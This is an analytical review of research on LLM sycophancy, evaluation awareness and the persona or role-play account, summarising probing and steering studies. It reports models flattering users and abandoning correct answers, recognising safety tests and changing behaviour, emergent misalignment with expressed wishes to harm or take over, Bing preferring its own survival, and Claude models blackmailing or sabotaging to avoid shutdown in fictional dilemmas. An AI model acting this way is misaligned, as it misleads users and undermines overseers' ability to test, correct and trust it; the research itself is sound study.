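If one mechanism were behind all these behaviors, "sycophancy" could still be a useful name for it, as "gravity" was for Newton. To look for mechanisms, researchers average a model's activations over responses that show a behavior and subtract the average over responses that don't. The result is a direction. If adding this direction to the activations makes the behavior more common, the direction has some part in causing it. A similarity of 1 between two directions means they are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

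Vennemeyer and colleagues compared directions for three behaviors: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user excessively. In the early layers of the model Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement had nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, though it rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout. When the researchers added any one of the three directions, the matching behavior increased while the other two hardly changed. This was also true in two smaller models.

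The two directions for agreement don't seem to just separate true statements from false ones. If the first direction represented only "say something false", adding it should also have made the model contradict users who were right, and it mostly didn't. A weakness of the experiment is that the researchers inserted the praise into the responses, in phrases such as "You are fantastic", so the direction for praise may represent stock compliments more than the flattery users would encounter.

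Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided agreement further. In their factual conversations, the model corrects a false claim, then gives in when the user objects. In their opinion conversations, it stays neutral at first, then adopts the user's view. They trained probes on one kind of conversation to detect when the model gives in and tested them on the other kind, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

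| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Similarity of the two directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Probes trained and tested on the same kind of conversation scored between 0.91 and 0.98 in both models. Giving in on facts and giving in on opinions therefore look much the same inside Gemma but different inside Llama. In Llama, adjusting the two directions separately reduced sycophancy about opinions to 7 percent, compared with 14 percent for a single combined direction.

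Baez and colleagues balanced the conversations for length, topic and several other features, but they warn that other differences could remain. If their results hold, the number of mechanisms that produce sycophantic agreement depends on the model, so there is no general answer to how many there are. A psychologist who finds that people estimate frequencies by how easily they recall examples can at least hope that other people do the same.

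### Three modes named after traits

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy differently, into three modes inspired by human psychology. In the first, a model agrees out of warmth, in the second to win approval, and in the third to avoid conflict. They defined each mode by traits from a personality questionnaire, such as gentleness, low sincerity and anxiety. They wrote instructions for each mode, gave these to a version of Gemma 2 along with 948 situations involving social pressure, and recorded its activations. From layer 14 on, a probe distinguished the modes perfectly, although the responses looked much alike.

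The perfect score is weak evidence that the model has different ways of being sycophantic. Its input contained different instructions for each mode, and we would expect its activations to reflect that either way. A probe could probably also have distinguished the same request written in French, German and Dutch.

Jain and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran a version without the instructions, relying on the situation alone to bring out each mode. The probe was still right 96.7 percent of the time. But a situation designed to invite flattery has to differ from one designed to threaten conflict, so the probe may have detected the kind of pressure rather than a mode of responding to it.

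Interventions should be a better test, but the results were mixed. Adding a mode's directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 percent of the change in behavior for approval-seeking and 86 percent for warmth, but only 40 percent for conflict avoidance. Removing the directions from a sycophantic run changed the model's predictions less than 7 percent as much as erasing the whole layer did. The researchers conclude that the model stores the same information in several places. That may be so, but the directions could also be just one of many traces left by the instructions, which the model still has access to.

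According to the abstract, the modes also rely on "distinct attention circuitry". But in their findings, Jain and colleagues report that the modes mostly share components and only the warm mode has specialized ones.

They say that the modes are hypotheses and that models needn't work as people do. But "conflict avoidance" suggests that the model agrees in order to avoid something, while the evidence is that it behaved like an anxious person when instructed to. Gigerenzer's complaint about one-word labels applies to the names of the modes at least as well as to "sycophancy".

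### How a stated opinion becomes a wrong answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the kind of process model that Gigerenzer wanted. It studies multiple-choice science questions that a model answers correctly unless the user suggests a wrong answer. In one example, the right answer is D, helium, but when the user says "I believe the answer is (B)", the model chooses B, hydrogen.

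Chen and colleagues' main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes text in 32 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. To find the layer at which the user's opinion takes effect, the researchers ran the model on the question without the opinion and saved its activations at the last word before the answer. They then ran it with the opinion, replaced the activations at one layer with the saved ones, and checked whether this restored the right answer.

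They also needed to separate the effect of the opinion from the ordinary process of finding an answer, so they used a version of the question with no opinion and with the labels on helium and hydrogen swapped. The model correctly answers B in this version, so its letter changes without any sycophancy. Replacing the activations made almost no difference before layer 17 in this version, but began to make a difference around layer 12 when the opinion was present. The opinion therefore reaches the position where the model will write its answer several layers before the model retrieves that answer, and the opinion then biases the retrieval.

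A small number of early attention heads carry the user's opinion. Removing one of them increased accuracy on the misleading questions by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by at most 6. Chen and colleagues also selected questions on which the model had followed the user every time. When they gave the four most important heads the outputs those heads would have had without the opinion, the model followed the user on only 13.5 percent of these questions.

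These heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice. When the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it or its letter, eight of the ten most important heads were the same. Eight of ten were also the same for questions without options, and when the user suggested the wrong answer only after the model had given the right one. But when the researchers copied a head's output into an unrelated question, it made the first question's wrong answer only slightly more likely. The output apparently means something like "the answer this user suggested", so it has little meaning in a conversation where nobody suggested that answer.

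If the user only asks "Are you sure?", they don't name another answer. Only four of the ten most important heads were the same in this case. Several of the others encode the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer, so the model gives a different one. The inference is reasonable, since the heads do help to change the answer, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence about the heads that carry opinions.

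The process model also fits what is known about training. Seven of the ten most important opinion heads were already among the top ten in the base model, but post-training more than doubled the average effect of the strongest heads. It hardly changed the heads that retrieve answers. The overlap with the base model agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models already defer to claims. They also found that base models mostly resist a bare "Are you sure?", so we would expect the heads behind giving in to that question to have little effect before post-training. Chen and colleagues compared the base model only on stated opinions, so this prediction has not been tested.

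Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models followed a named wrong answer on 12 to 52 percent of questions when the claim came before the question, and on 61 to 100 percent when it came as a reply. This difference remains hard to explain, because if mostly the same heads are involved in both cases, something else must make the reply so much more effective. Chen and colleagues' results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and in the two other models they tested, the opinion was spread across more heads.

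### Putting the four questions to sycophancy

The first of the four questions is whether researchers can measure sycophancy separately from the behavior it is supposed to explain. They can measure some of its causes, such as the scores a reward model gives to agreement, but a general measure is harder to find. Yang and colleagues derived a direction from questions about opinions and added it to three models while the models answered users with mistaken beliefs. On a scale of 0 to 100, sycophancy rose by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in OLMo 3. The procedure therefore gave a useful measure for the first two models and a doubtful one for OLMo 3.

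We can't tell from the word "sycophancy" alone when a model won't be sycophantic. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 18 percent of those where the user pushed back. Nobody could have predicted these differences just from knowing that Claude is somewhat sycophantic. Yao and colleagues offer a better basis for prediction on factual questions, because they say that a model will keep its answer if that answer's lead is larger than the effect of the user's claim.

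Chen and colleagues found some steps that an experimenter can alter for wrong answers that the user names. Researchers can push a model in one direction or another on praise and emotional validation, but they don't yet have a comparable sequence of steps for these.

Developers want to know if fixing one kind of sycophancy will fix the rest, so whether findings carry over between kinds is partly a practical question. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model against one kind at a time. The table shows the percentage-point difference between how often the model showed each kind after training and how often people did, when responding to requests for advice.

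| Trained against | Validation | Indirectness | Accepting the framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 | 73 | 30 |
| Validation | −12 | 36 | 27 |
| Indirectness | 6 | −4 | 18 |
| Accepting the framing | 53 | 67 | 32 |

Training against indirectness nearly eliminated excess validation too, so these two may have a common source. But even training directly against accepting the user's framing didn't reduce it. Other researchers had adjusted the same model to be more truthful, using a method known to reduce agreement with false claims, but their version was about as validating and indirect as the original.

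OpenAI said it had made GPT-5 less sycophantic than its predecessors. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was less validating and much less indirect than GPT-4o when people asked for advice. But when users made statements that rested on doubtful assumptions, GPT-5 went along with those assumptions more often than any of the other ten models did.

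## Whether situational awareness explains how models behave when tested

"Situational awareness" covers even more than "sycophancy" does. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues called a model situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognize whether it is in testing or in real use. They worried that such a model could pass its safety tests and then act harmfully after release. A year later, in *Me, Myself, and AI*, Rudolf Laine and colleagues widened the term to a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Their benchmark groups together several abilities:

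- knowing facts about itself, such as that it is a language model
- predicting its own behavior
- recognizing text that it wrote
- telling whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use
- following instructions that depend on knowing what it is

These abilities needn't go together. A model whose training text included many articles about it may correctly name the company that made it but fail to identify whether a particular conversation is a test. Journalists use the term even more loosely. Fortune (2025) explained it as an ability to perceive one's environment and predict future events, which good drivers also have.

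Researchers who use situational awareness to explain behavior usually mean only evaluation awareness, the part that concerns whether someone is testing the model. Developers rely on safety tests to decide whether to release a model. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes the tests, the results will make it look safer than it is.

### Three claims in one explanation

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in a test, and a researcher explains the refusal by saying the model was aware of the test. This explanation is correct only if the model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently as a result. The model doesn't also have to say that it is being tested, although such statements are often the easiest evidence to collect.

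For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "I think you're testing me" during a test for political sycophancy, as Fortune reported. It was right, which is some evidence that it can recognize tests. But noticing the test doesn't show that Sonnet would have answered an ordinary user differently.

People often conflate the claim that models notice tests with the claim that they change their behaviour in response. According to the headline of The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the models also "adjust their behaviour accordingly", and the article gives one model a single score of 60 percent for evaluation awareness. We can't tell how much of that score comes from noticing and how much from adjusting.

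### Telling a test from real use

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open models could tell which of 500 chat transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, while people had scored 0.819. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance.

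Post-training affected the score more than size did. Within a family of models, training to follow instructions raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by only about 0.07. All these models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't show how well the largest current models recognize tests.

A model could also score well without recognizing tests, by relying on the lettered options and tidy wording that are common in test questions but rare in real users' requests. To separate recognizing a test from recognizing its format, Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts in which some test questions look like casual chat and some real requests look like test questions. On these prompts, most of the models that had done well did little better than guessing, or worse.

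| Model | Chat transcripts | Format separated from purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.667 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.644 | 0.491 |

On items in test format, the Gemma and Llama models were right about more than 90 percent of the test questions but almost none of the real requests, because they were detecting the format. The best score on this set was 0.622.

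The models' activations contain more information than their answers do. When Nayan and colleagues reworded one set of questions about whether a prompt came from a test, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, but a probe trained on the original wording scored at least 0.98 on the reworded questions. They conclude that rewording changes the model's answer but not its internal distinction between tests and real use. This may overstate the result, because the probe was trained on questions of the same kind, and rewording did not change their content. When they trained probes on separate material and tested them on the prompts that separate format from purpose, the probes scored between 0.63 and 0.75 at the best layers of ten Gemma models. So the models seem to represent something about tests beyond their format, but much less clearly than the 0.98 suggests.

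### Recognizing a test and mentioning it

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what six open models represent with what they write. The researchers built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt mentions a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In all six models, the probe could distinguish benchmark questions from real conversations, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer. Comparing benchmark questions with real conversations doesn't separate format from purpose either.

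The models rarely mentioned being tested: another model judged 3,000 responses from each and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 percent of them. The probe's scores for how much a prompt resembled a test also did not reliably predict whether the model would mention one. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well as the probe.

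Part of the reason for the low correlations is arithmetic. If a share p of responses mention a test, and the probe ranks all of those above all the others, the rank correlation is still only

√3 × √(p × (1 − p))

For Qwen3-32B, where p is about 5 percent, the maximum correlation is 0.39. The actual correlation was 0.19, about half of that, though a random direction reached 0.13. Nemotron mentioned a test in only 0.17 percent of its responses, which makes its maximum 0.07, so we can learn almost nothing about that model from a low correlation.

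The training of the Olmo 3 models provides better evidence that recognizing tests and mentioning them are separate. Heidari and colleagues found that the base model already had an internal direction for tests. This direction changed when the developers trained the model on example responses, then stayed almost the same, with a similarity of at least 0.998 between stages. But *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that on five safety benchmarks, mentions of tests rose during the training on examples, collapsed during preference training, and rose again in the last stage. A researcher who counted only mentions would conclude that the model had stopped recognizing tests and then started again.

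A model's behavior can also depend on recognizing a test when the model doesn't mention it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a kind of optional note to computer code more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the models' reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer, until it no longer mentioned a test. One model still added the notes 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. The experiment doesn't show how common this is, because these models had been trained to behave differently in tests.

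### One correlation in fifteen

Different measures of evaluation awareness should agree if they track the same thing. Nayan and colleagues tested this using six measures for most of their models, including detection in chat transcripts, detection with format separated from purpose, the strength of the internal signal, and how much a change of framing altered the model's response to harmful requests. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures, one was significant.

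Detection in transcripts correlated at −0.18 with detection when format was separated from purpose, and at −0.11 with the internal signal. With about 34 models, a correlation must reach roughly 0.34 to be significant, so the study could have missed weak relationships. But if all six measures tracked one ability, we would expect strong correlations between them.

The exception was a correlation of −0.79 between detecting tests and being swayed by framing. The models that were best at recognizing tests changed their behavior least when the researchers described a harmful request as real, graded or hypothetical. We would expect the opposite if recognizing tests made models behave differently in them. Model size didn't explain the correlation, which was still −0.77 after controlling for the number of parameters. Perhaps thorough post-training makes models both better at classifying transcripts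 and more consistent about refusing.

### More refusals and more compliance

Researchers have used evaluation awareness to explain both good and bad behavior. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing evaluation awareness makes models do more covert harm and adding it makes them do less. One of his examples was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features associated with tests. The natural explanation is that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested.

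In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found something closer to the reverse. An earlier version of the title mentioned the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to behave differently when they know they are being watched. Abdelnabi and Salem trained a probe on passages in which three models' reasoning mentioned a test, then edited the models to strengthen or weaken the direction the probe had found. They measured how often each model carried out harmful requests that named either a real institution or an obviously invented one.

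| Model | Institution | Unedited | Awareness weakened | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ | Invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | Invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen | Invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Strengthening awareness increased compliance in every row of the table. Weakening it reduced compliance in two models but roughly doubled it in Qwen3. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that a model that believes a request is a test may try to please the examiner or ignore the consequences. For Qwen3, they suggest that awareness of tests had been suppressing harmful actions. Both explanations are plausible, but together they would fit almost any row.

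Strengthening QwQ's awareness of being tested made it less cautious, even though the unedited model was more cautious when its reasoning mentioned a test. It carried out 16 percent of those requests, compared with 39 percent of the rest. Abdelnabi and Salem think the requests that didn't make QwQ think of a test were less harmful. The effects of editing were also significant only on the set of requests described here, where a program could check whether the model had complied, and not on two other sets, where a model judged compliance.

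Psychologists had the same problem when they used representativeness to explain both the gambler's fallacy and the hot hand. With situational awareness, the problem arises because a belief doesn't determine behavior by itself. Suppose two shop assistants realize that a customer is really an inspector. One becomes more helpful and the other stricter about the rules, because they have different ideas of what the inspector wants. To predict what a model will do when it recognizes a test, we need to know what it has learned to do in tests.

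### "This is real" and "this is graded"

Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, sometimes telling them directly that the situation was real and sometimes that a grader would assess the response. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests, 12.2 percent when told the situation was real, and 13.2 percent when told the response would be graded.

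Mentioning a grader reduced compliance, and so did the assurance that the situation is real. If awareness of tests makes models more cautious, it would explain the effect of the grader but not that of the assurance. If awareness makes models comply more, it would explain the effect of the assurance but not that of the grader.

Either version could still be defended. Few real users announce that their situation is real, so perhaps the announcement leads models to represent the situation as a test. This may be true, and a researcher could check by using a probe to see whether the announcement moves a model's activations toward tests or toward real use. Without such a check, this explanation only makes the label fit the results.

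A simpler explanation is that both sentences suggest the response will matter to someone, and that models are more careful when it does. Adding text does not by itself cause the drop, because two other framings changed average compliance by only 0.1 points. The simpler explanation also fits the 30-point rise in Qwen2-7B's compliance when the researchers called a situation hypothetical. But in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outright refusals fell from 16.5 to 10.7 percent while compliance rose only from 11.2 to 11.4 percent. Most of the difference was a rise in ambiguous responses, so whether that model became less safe depends on how one counts them.

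### Inserting and removing the thought of a test

A model may mention a test more often when a request looks dangerous, and also refuse dangerous requests more often, without the one causing the other. To find out whether the mention matters, researchers can change the reasoning and leave the request alone. In May 2026, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff reported doing this with eight open models and four benchmarks, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They made three comparisons:

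- They ran each model ten times on each prompt and compared the runs that happened to mention a test with the runs that didn't.
- They inserted a sentence about being tested into reasoning that had none and let the model continue. As a control, they inserted a sentence in which the model reflects on its own thinking without mentioning a test.
- They cut the reasoning off just before the first mention of a test and had the model continue until it finished without one. As a control, they cut it off just after the mention.

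Most of the effects were small as measured by Cohen's ω, on which 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. Inserting a sentence a third of the way through the reasoning had an effect of at most 0.06 on any benchmark, and removing mentions of a test had an effect of at most 0.12. When models mentioned a test on their own, their answers shifted by at most 3.7 percentage points.

Inserting the sentence at the start of the reasoning had more effect. On the political questions, it made models 11.3 points more likely to give a noncommittal answer. The researchers infer that models settle on an answer early, so a later mention of a test reflects the answer more than it causes it. The result is consistent with this, but the effect could also be larger because a sentence at the start has more reasoning left to influence.

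Some models differed greatly from the average. GPT-OSS-120B moved 26 points toward left-leaning political answers, while other models that changed became noncommittal, and these movements partly cancelled out. On the safety benchmark, most of the effect came from Qwen3-32B.

Aranguri and Bloom had come to a different conclusion in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, which the AI company Goodfire published the same month. They studied Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests written to get past a model's safeguards. They sampled continuations from just before and just after the sentence where Kimi mentions a test, and found that the sentence itself changes how often Kimi complies. Kimi was also one of the eight models in the other study, where its behavior on the safety benchmark hardly changed.

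Both results could be right if the requests differed in how likely the model already was to refuse them. Suppose thinking about a test doubles the odds that a model refuses. If the model would otherwise refuse half the time, refusals rise to 67 percent. If it would already refuse 98 percent of the time, they rise only to 99. Knecht and colleagues note that their models seldom behaved unsafely to begin with, which left little room for improvement. Requests designed to get past safeguards are more likely to be ones that a model refuses only some of the time.

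Mentions of a test are also hard to remove because models often repeat them. Knecht and colleagues often reached their limit of 20 attempts before a model finished without mentioning a test again. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) applied Aranguri and Bloom's method to Qwen3-32B, and the model brought up the same kind of test again in 66 percent of the continuations. In more than half of those cases, it did so in the next sentence. Something earlier in the text must already have made the model likely to mention a test. If the deleted sentence only reflected that tendency, deleting it may leave the cause of the behavior in place, and a small effect from removal doesn't show that recognizing tests has little effect on behavior.

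### Which test the model expects

Zhuang and Aranguri's main finding may explain some of the opposite results. They found that Qwen3-32B behaved very differently when it mentioned a test of its abilities, such as following instructions, than when it mentioned a test of its limits, such as whether it would refuse. They took the 55 FORTRESS requests that most often made the model mention a test and ran each one 500 times.

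| What the reasoning mentions | Share of responses | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65% | 35% |
| A test of abilities | 10% | 43% |
| A test of limits | 11% | 80% |
| Both | 7% | 54% |
| A test of an unspecified kind | 4% | 77% |

A single rate of evaluation awareness would hide this. Suppose two models both mention a test in 20 percent of their responses and have the refusal rates in the table. If one always expects a test of abilities in those responses and the other always expects a test of limits, the first will refuse 36 percent of requests overall and the second 44 percent.

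To see whether the kind of test matters, the researchers inserted different sentences into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test. The model refused 49 percent of the time when the sentence described a test of following complex instructions, 59 percent when it mentioned a test without specifying the kind, and 71 percent when it described a test of the model's ability to refuse. Compared with the unspecified sentence, 10 of the 11 specific ones moved refusals in the expected direction. The exception was a sentence about whether the model could generate such content, which made refusals slightly more common although the researchers had counted it as a test of abilities.

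The difference of 22 points between the two extremes probably overstates the effect. A sentence about the ability to refuse is close to a hint to refuse, as Zhuang and Aranguri acknowledge. When the inserted sentences said only that the test was for capabilities or for safety, the difference was about 6 points. The 22-point difference also came mostly from the 21 most influential of the 52 requests. It averaged less than 5 points among the other 31, which implies an average of about 47 among those 21. The kind of test seems to matter mainly for requests that the model might either refuse or comply with.

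The same pattern appeared in another model, OLMo 3 32B, and there is a hint of something similar in a Claude model. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a report in which Anthropic suppressed several internal directions it had linked to evaluation awareness. Suppressing the one that separates testing from conversation moderately increased misbehavior. Suppressing the others had much smaller effects, though all of them had the same name.

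Abdelnabi and Salem found that Qwen3-32B complied more both when they strengthened its awareness of being tested and when they weakened it. This may be because the model expects two kinds of test, some of its limits and some of its abilities. Without intervention, it expects tests of its limits more often, so weakening its awareness would remove a reason to refuse. Strengthening its awareness could have given it a reason to comply, because when Zhuang and Aranguri pushed the same model toward awareness, the share of its mentions of testing that concerned only abilities rose from 29 to 57 percent, and the share that concerned only limits fell from 44 to 19 percent.

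This is a conjecture, since the two teams used different requests and different internal directions. But it gives us a prediction that the word "awareness" alone does not. QwQ complied less when its awareness was weakened, so if the conjecture is right, its reasoning before any editing should mention tests of its abilities more often than tests of its limits.

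## Whether role-play explains model behavior

Some researchers describe a model's behavior as role-play to avoid attributing human motives to it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love to others. It reportedly told one user that, if forced to choose, it would probably put its own survival before his. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposed thinking of such a chatbot as playing a character who wants to survive.

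The role-play argument starts from the base model, which only continues text. Developers can turn it into a chatbot by putting a short script before the user's message that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then whatever that assistant would write next. As the conversation goes on, the user's messages add to the description or override it, and the character changes. The training text contains many rejected lovers and AIs that fight for survival, so a user can lead the model to play either one, even by accident.

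Shanahan and his colleagues argue that a model keeps a range of characters open and narrows it as it writes, rather than settling on one in advance. They compare this to a chatbot playing twenty questions. When the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have chosen one object at the start. A model that writes private notes first could settle on an object, or perhaps on a character.

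### "It was only role-playing"

Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot's output as role-play "all the way down". On this view, a model that gives sound advice is playing a helpful assistant, and one that threatens blackmail is playing a rogue AI. Novels, screenplays and web forums contain almost every kind of character, so we can find one to fit any output. If we choose the character after reading the output, the output isn't evidence that we chose correctly, just as the gambler's fallacy wasn't evidence for a resemblance that psychologists picked afterwards. Shanahan and colleagues mainly wanted a vocabulary for describing chatbots. Role-play works well for that purpose, but not for explaining why a model made a particular threat.

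People who say that a model was *only* role-playing also imply a contrast with real motives. The contrast makes sense for a human actor, who has beliefs and plans apart from his character's. But Shanahan and colleagues deny that a base model has any goals of its own behind the character, so on their account there are no real motives to contrast with the role. Role-play can also do real harm. As they point out, a user tricked by a chatbot into sending real money will take little comfort from learning that it was playing a part.

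Testing whether a model is playing a part requires specifying what playing a part involves. If a model does it as an actor does, it should drop the part when the context changes and keep representing the character's false beliefs as false. Researchers can check both, and a model may do one without the other.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest a further test to find out why a model says something false. A model that is making things up will give a different answer each time it regenerates its reply. A model with outdated information will keep giving the same one, for example that France are the football world champions. A model playing a liar may also be consistent with any one listener, but it has to adjust its lies to what each listener knows. If it is selling an overpriced car to one buyer who knows only the mileage and another who knows only the age, it should lie to the first about the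 age and to the second about the mileage. An experimenter can detect this by playing both buyers. Evidence could therefore refute the claim that a model is playing a deceptive character, but not the broader claim that it is playing some character.

Their paper is about base models, and they said it was unclear how far the idea would survive further training.

### From many characters to one assistant

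Three researchers at Anthropic extended the idea to trained assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use "persona" for a character, with its own traits and goals, that a language model learns to simulate. They don't claim the idea as their own. It has four steps:

1. In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, it learns to simulate many personas. To continue a story about a man who secretly wants the job his friend is applying for, it has to represent what each of them knows and wants.
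2. Developers present a user's request as part of a dialogue between the user and a character called the Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's lines.
3. Post-training selects and refines the Assistant's persona. Each training response makes the model more likely to write as the kind of character who would have given that response.
4. The persona's traits then largely determine how the model behaves, even in situations that its training didn't cover.

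In its strictest form, the third step applies Bayes' rule, with training responses as the evidence. Suppose the odds are 1 to 999 that the Assistant is malicious rather than helpful. A malicious programmer slips a security hole into half of their programs, and a helpful one leaves a hole in 5 percent by mistake. Each training example with a hole multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so after three examples the odds are about even. But if the user asks for the hole, perhaps to teach a class, both programmers will usually supply it, so the examples barely change the odds.

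Marks and colleagues think the strict form is somewhat too strong, but they give several kinds of evidence for the general idea. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why post-training would have rewarded this, but a model that draws on human characters might well write it. Lukas Berglund's team trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. Other researchers found a direction in models' activations that tracks how much a model is writing as an assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals.

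### Misconduct that spreads

The role-play account's riskiest prediction is that training an assistant to misbehave in one narrow way will make it misbehave in others, unless the user asked for the misbehavior. Researchers call this spread of misbehavior emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, a model trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world.

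*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) measured misalignment in three models before and after training on bad medical advice. The models answered 24 open-ended questions 50 times each. None of the answers were misaligned before the training. Afterwards, 12.6 percent were misaligned for Qwen 2.5 14B, 10 percent for Qwen3 8B and 6 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

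The persona account also has to explain why most answers were still not misaligned. One explanation is that bad advice fits a careless doctor as well as a malicious one. Suppose the model starts with 19 careless characters for every malicious one, and both kinds are equally likely to give bad advice. Training will make a competent doctor less likely, but the ratio of 19 to 1 won't change, so the Assistant will be malicious at most 5 percent of the time. This is close to the result for Llama, but only because I chose 19. To predict the result, researchers would have to measure, before training, how strongly the base model connects bad advice with malice.

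Marks and colleagues also describe evidence from inside a model. A study of GPT-4o found a feature, or recognizable pattern of activations, that became more active after this kind of training. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening or weakening it made misconduct more or less common, so experimenters can alter one step in the proposed explanation.

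The second half of the prediction concerns inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behavior. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When later given no instruction, the models rarely misbehaved, as the persona account predicts. But the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the misconduct back, and "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also did so to some degree.

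The persona account does not easily explain the last result, because a character who obeys malicious instructions has no reason to turn malicious when told that it writes secure code. Perhaps the models had learned to misbehave when given instructions that resembled those in their training.

Wichers and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting*, have an explanation that doesn't mention characters at all. Roughly, it is

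change in ordinary use = k × (trait in the training responses − trait the training prompt already produces)

where k is how much of the change carries over from the training prompts to ordinary ones. Suppose the training responses score 80 out of 100 for brevity, and k is 0.5. If the training prompt asks for brevity and already gets 76, the model has only 4 points left to learn, and ordinary responses change by 2. If the request gets 90, training pushes the model the other way, and its ordinary responses become longer.

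The test used half of 3,372 instructions for training and half for evaluation, with training responses that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts but hardly any briefer. In at least one case, asking for a trait produced more of it than the training responses had, and training reduced the trait, as the formula predicts.

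The two explanations often fit the same findings. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on well-behaved responses reduced misconduct more when the responses followed an instruction to stop at nothing. On the persona account, behaving well despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of good character. On the other account, the instruction produces more misconduct for the training to remove.

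The formula and the persona account differ on traits that are missing from the training responses. The formula doesn't explain why insecure code should change what a model writes about humanity. The persona account does, because people who sabotage code are more likely than others to have bad intentions. It therefore better explains why misconduct spreads, while the formula may be enough to explain why a request keeps it from spreading.

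### What carries over to new situations

If the Assistant has one character, what it learns in one situation should also affect its behavior in others. Kutasov and colleagues tested several kinds of training on fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI that is about to be shut down discovers that the person responsible is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

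| Added training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about its values | 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The second row is surprising on the persona account, because about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation should be strong evidence of good character, yet they hardly helped. One could reply that an AI that behaves well without comment may not have noticed the temptation. This reply fits the third row, where the responses discussed the ethics of the situation and the improvement was large. The reply would be more convincing if someone had predicted the difference between the two rows.

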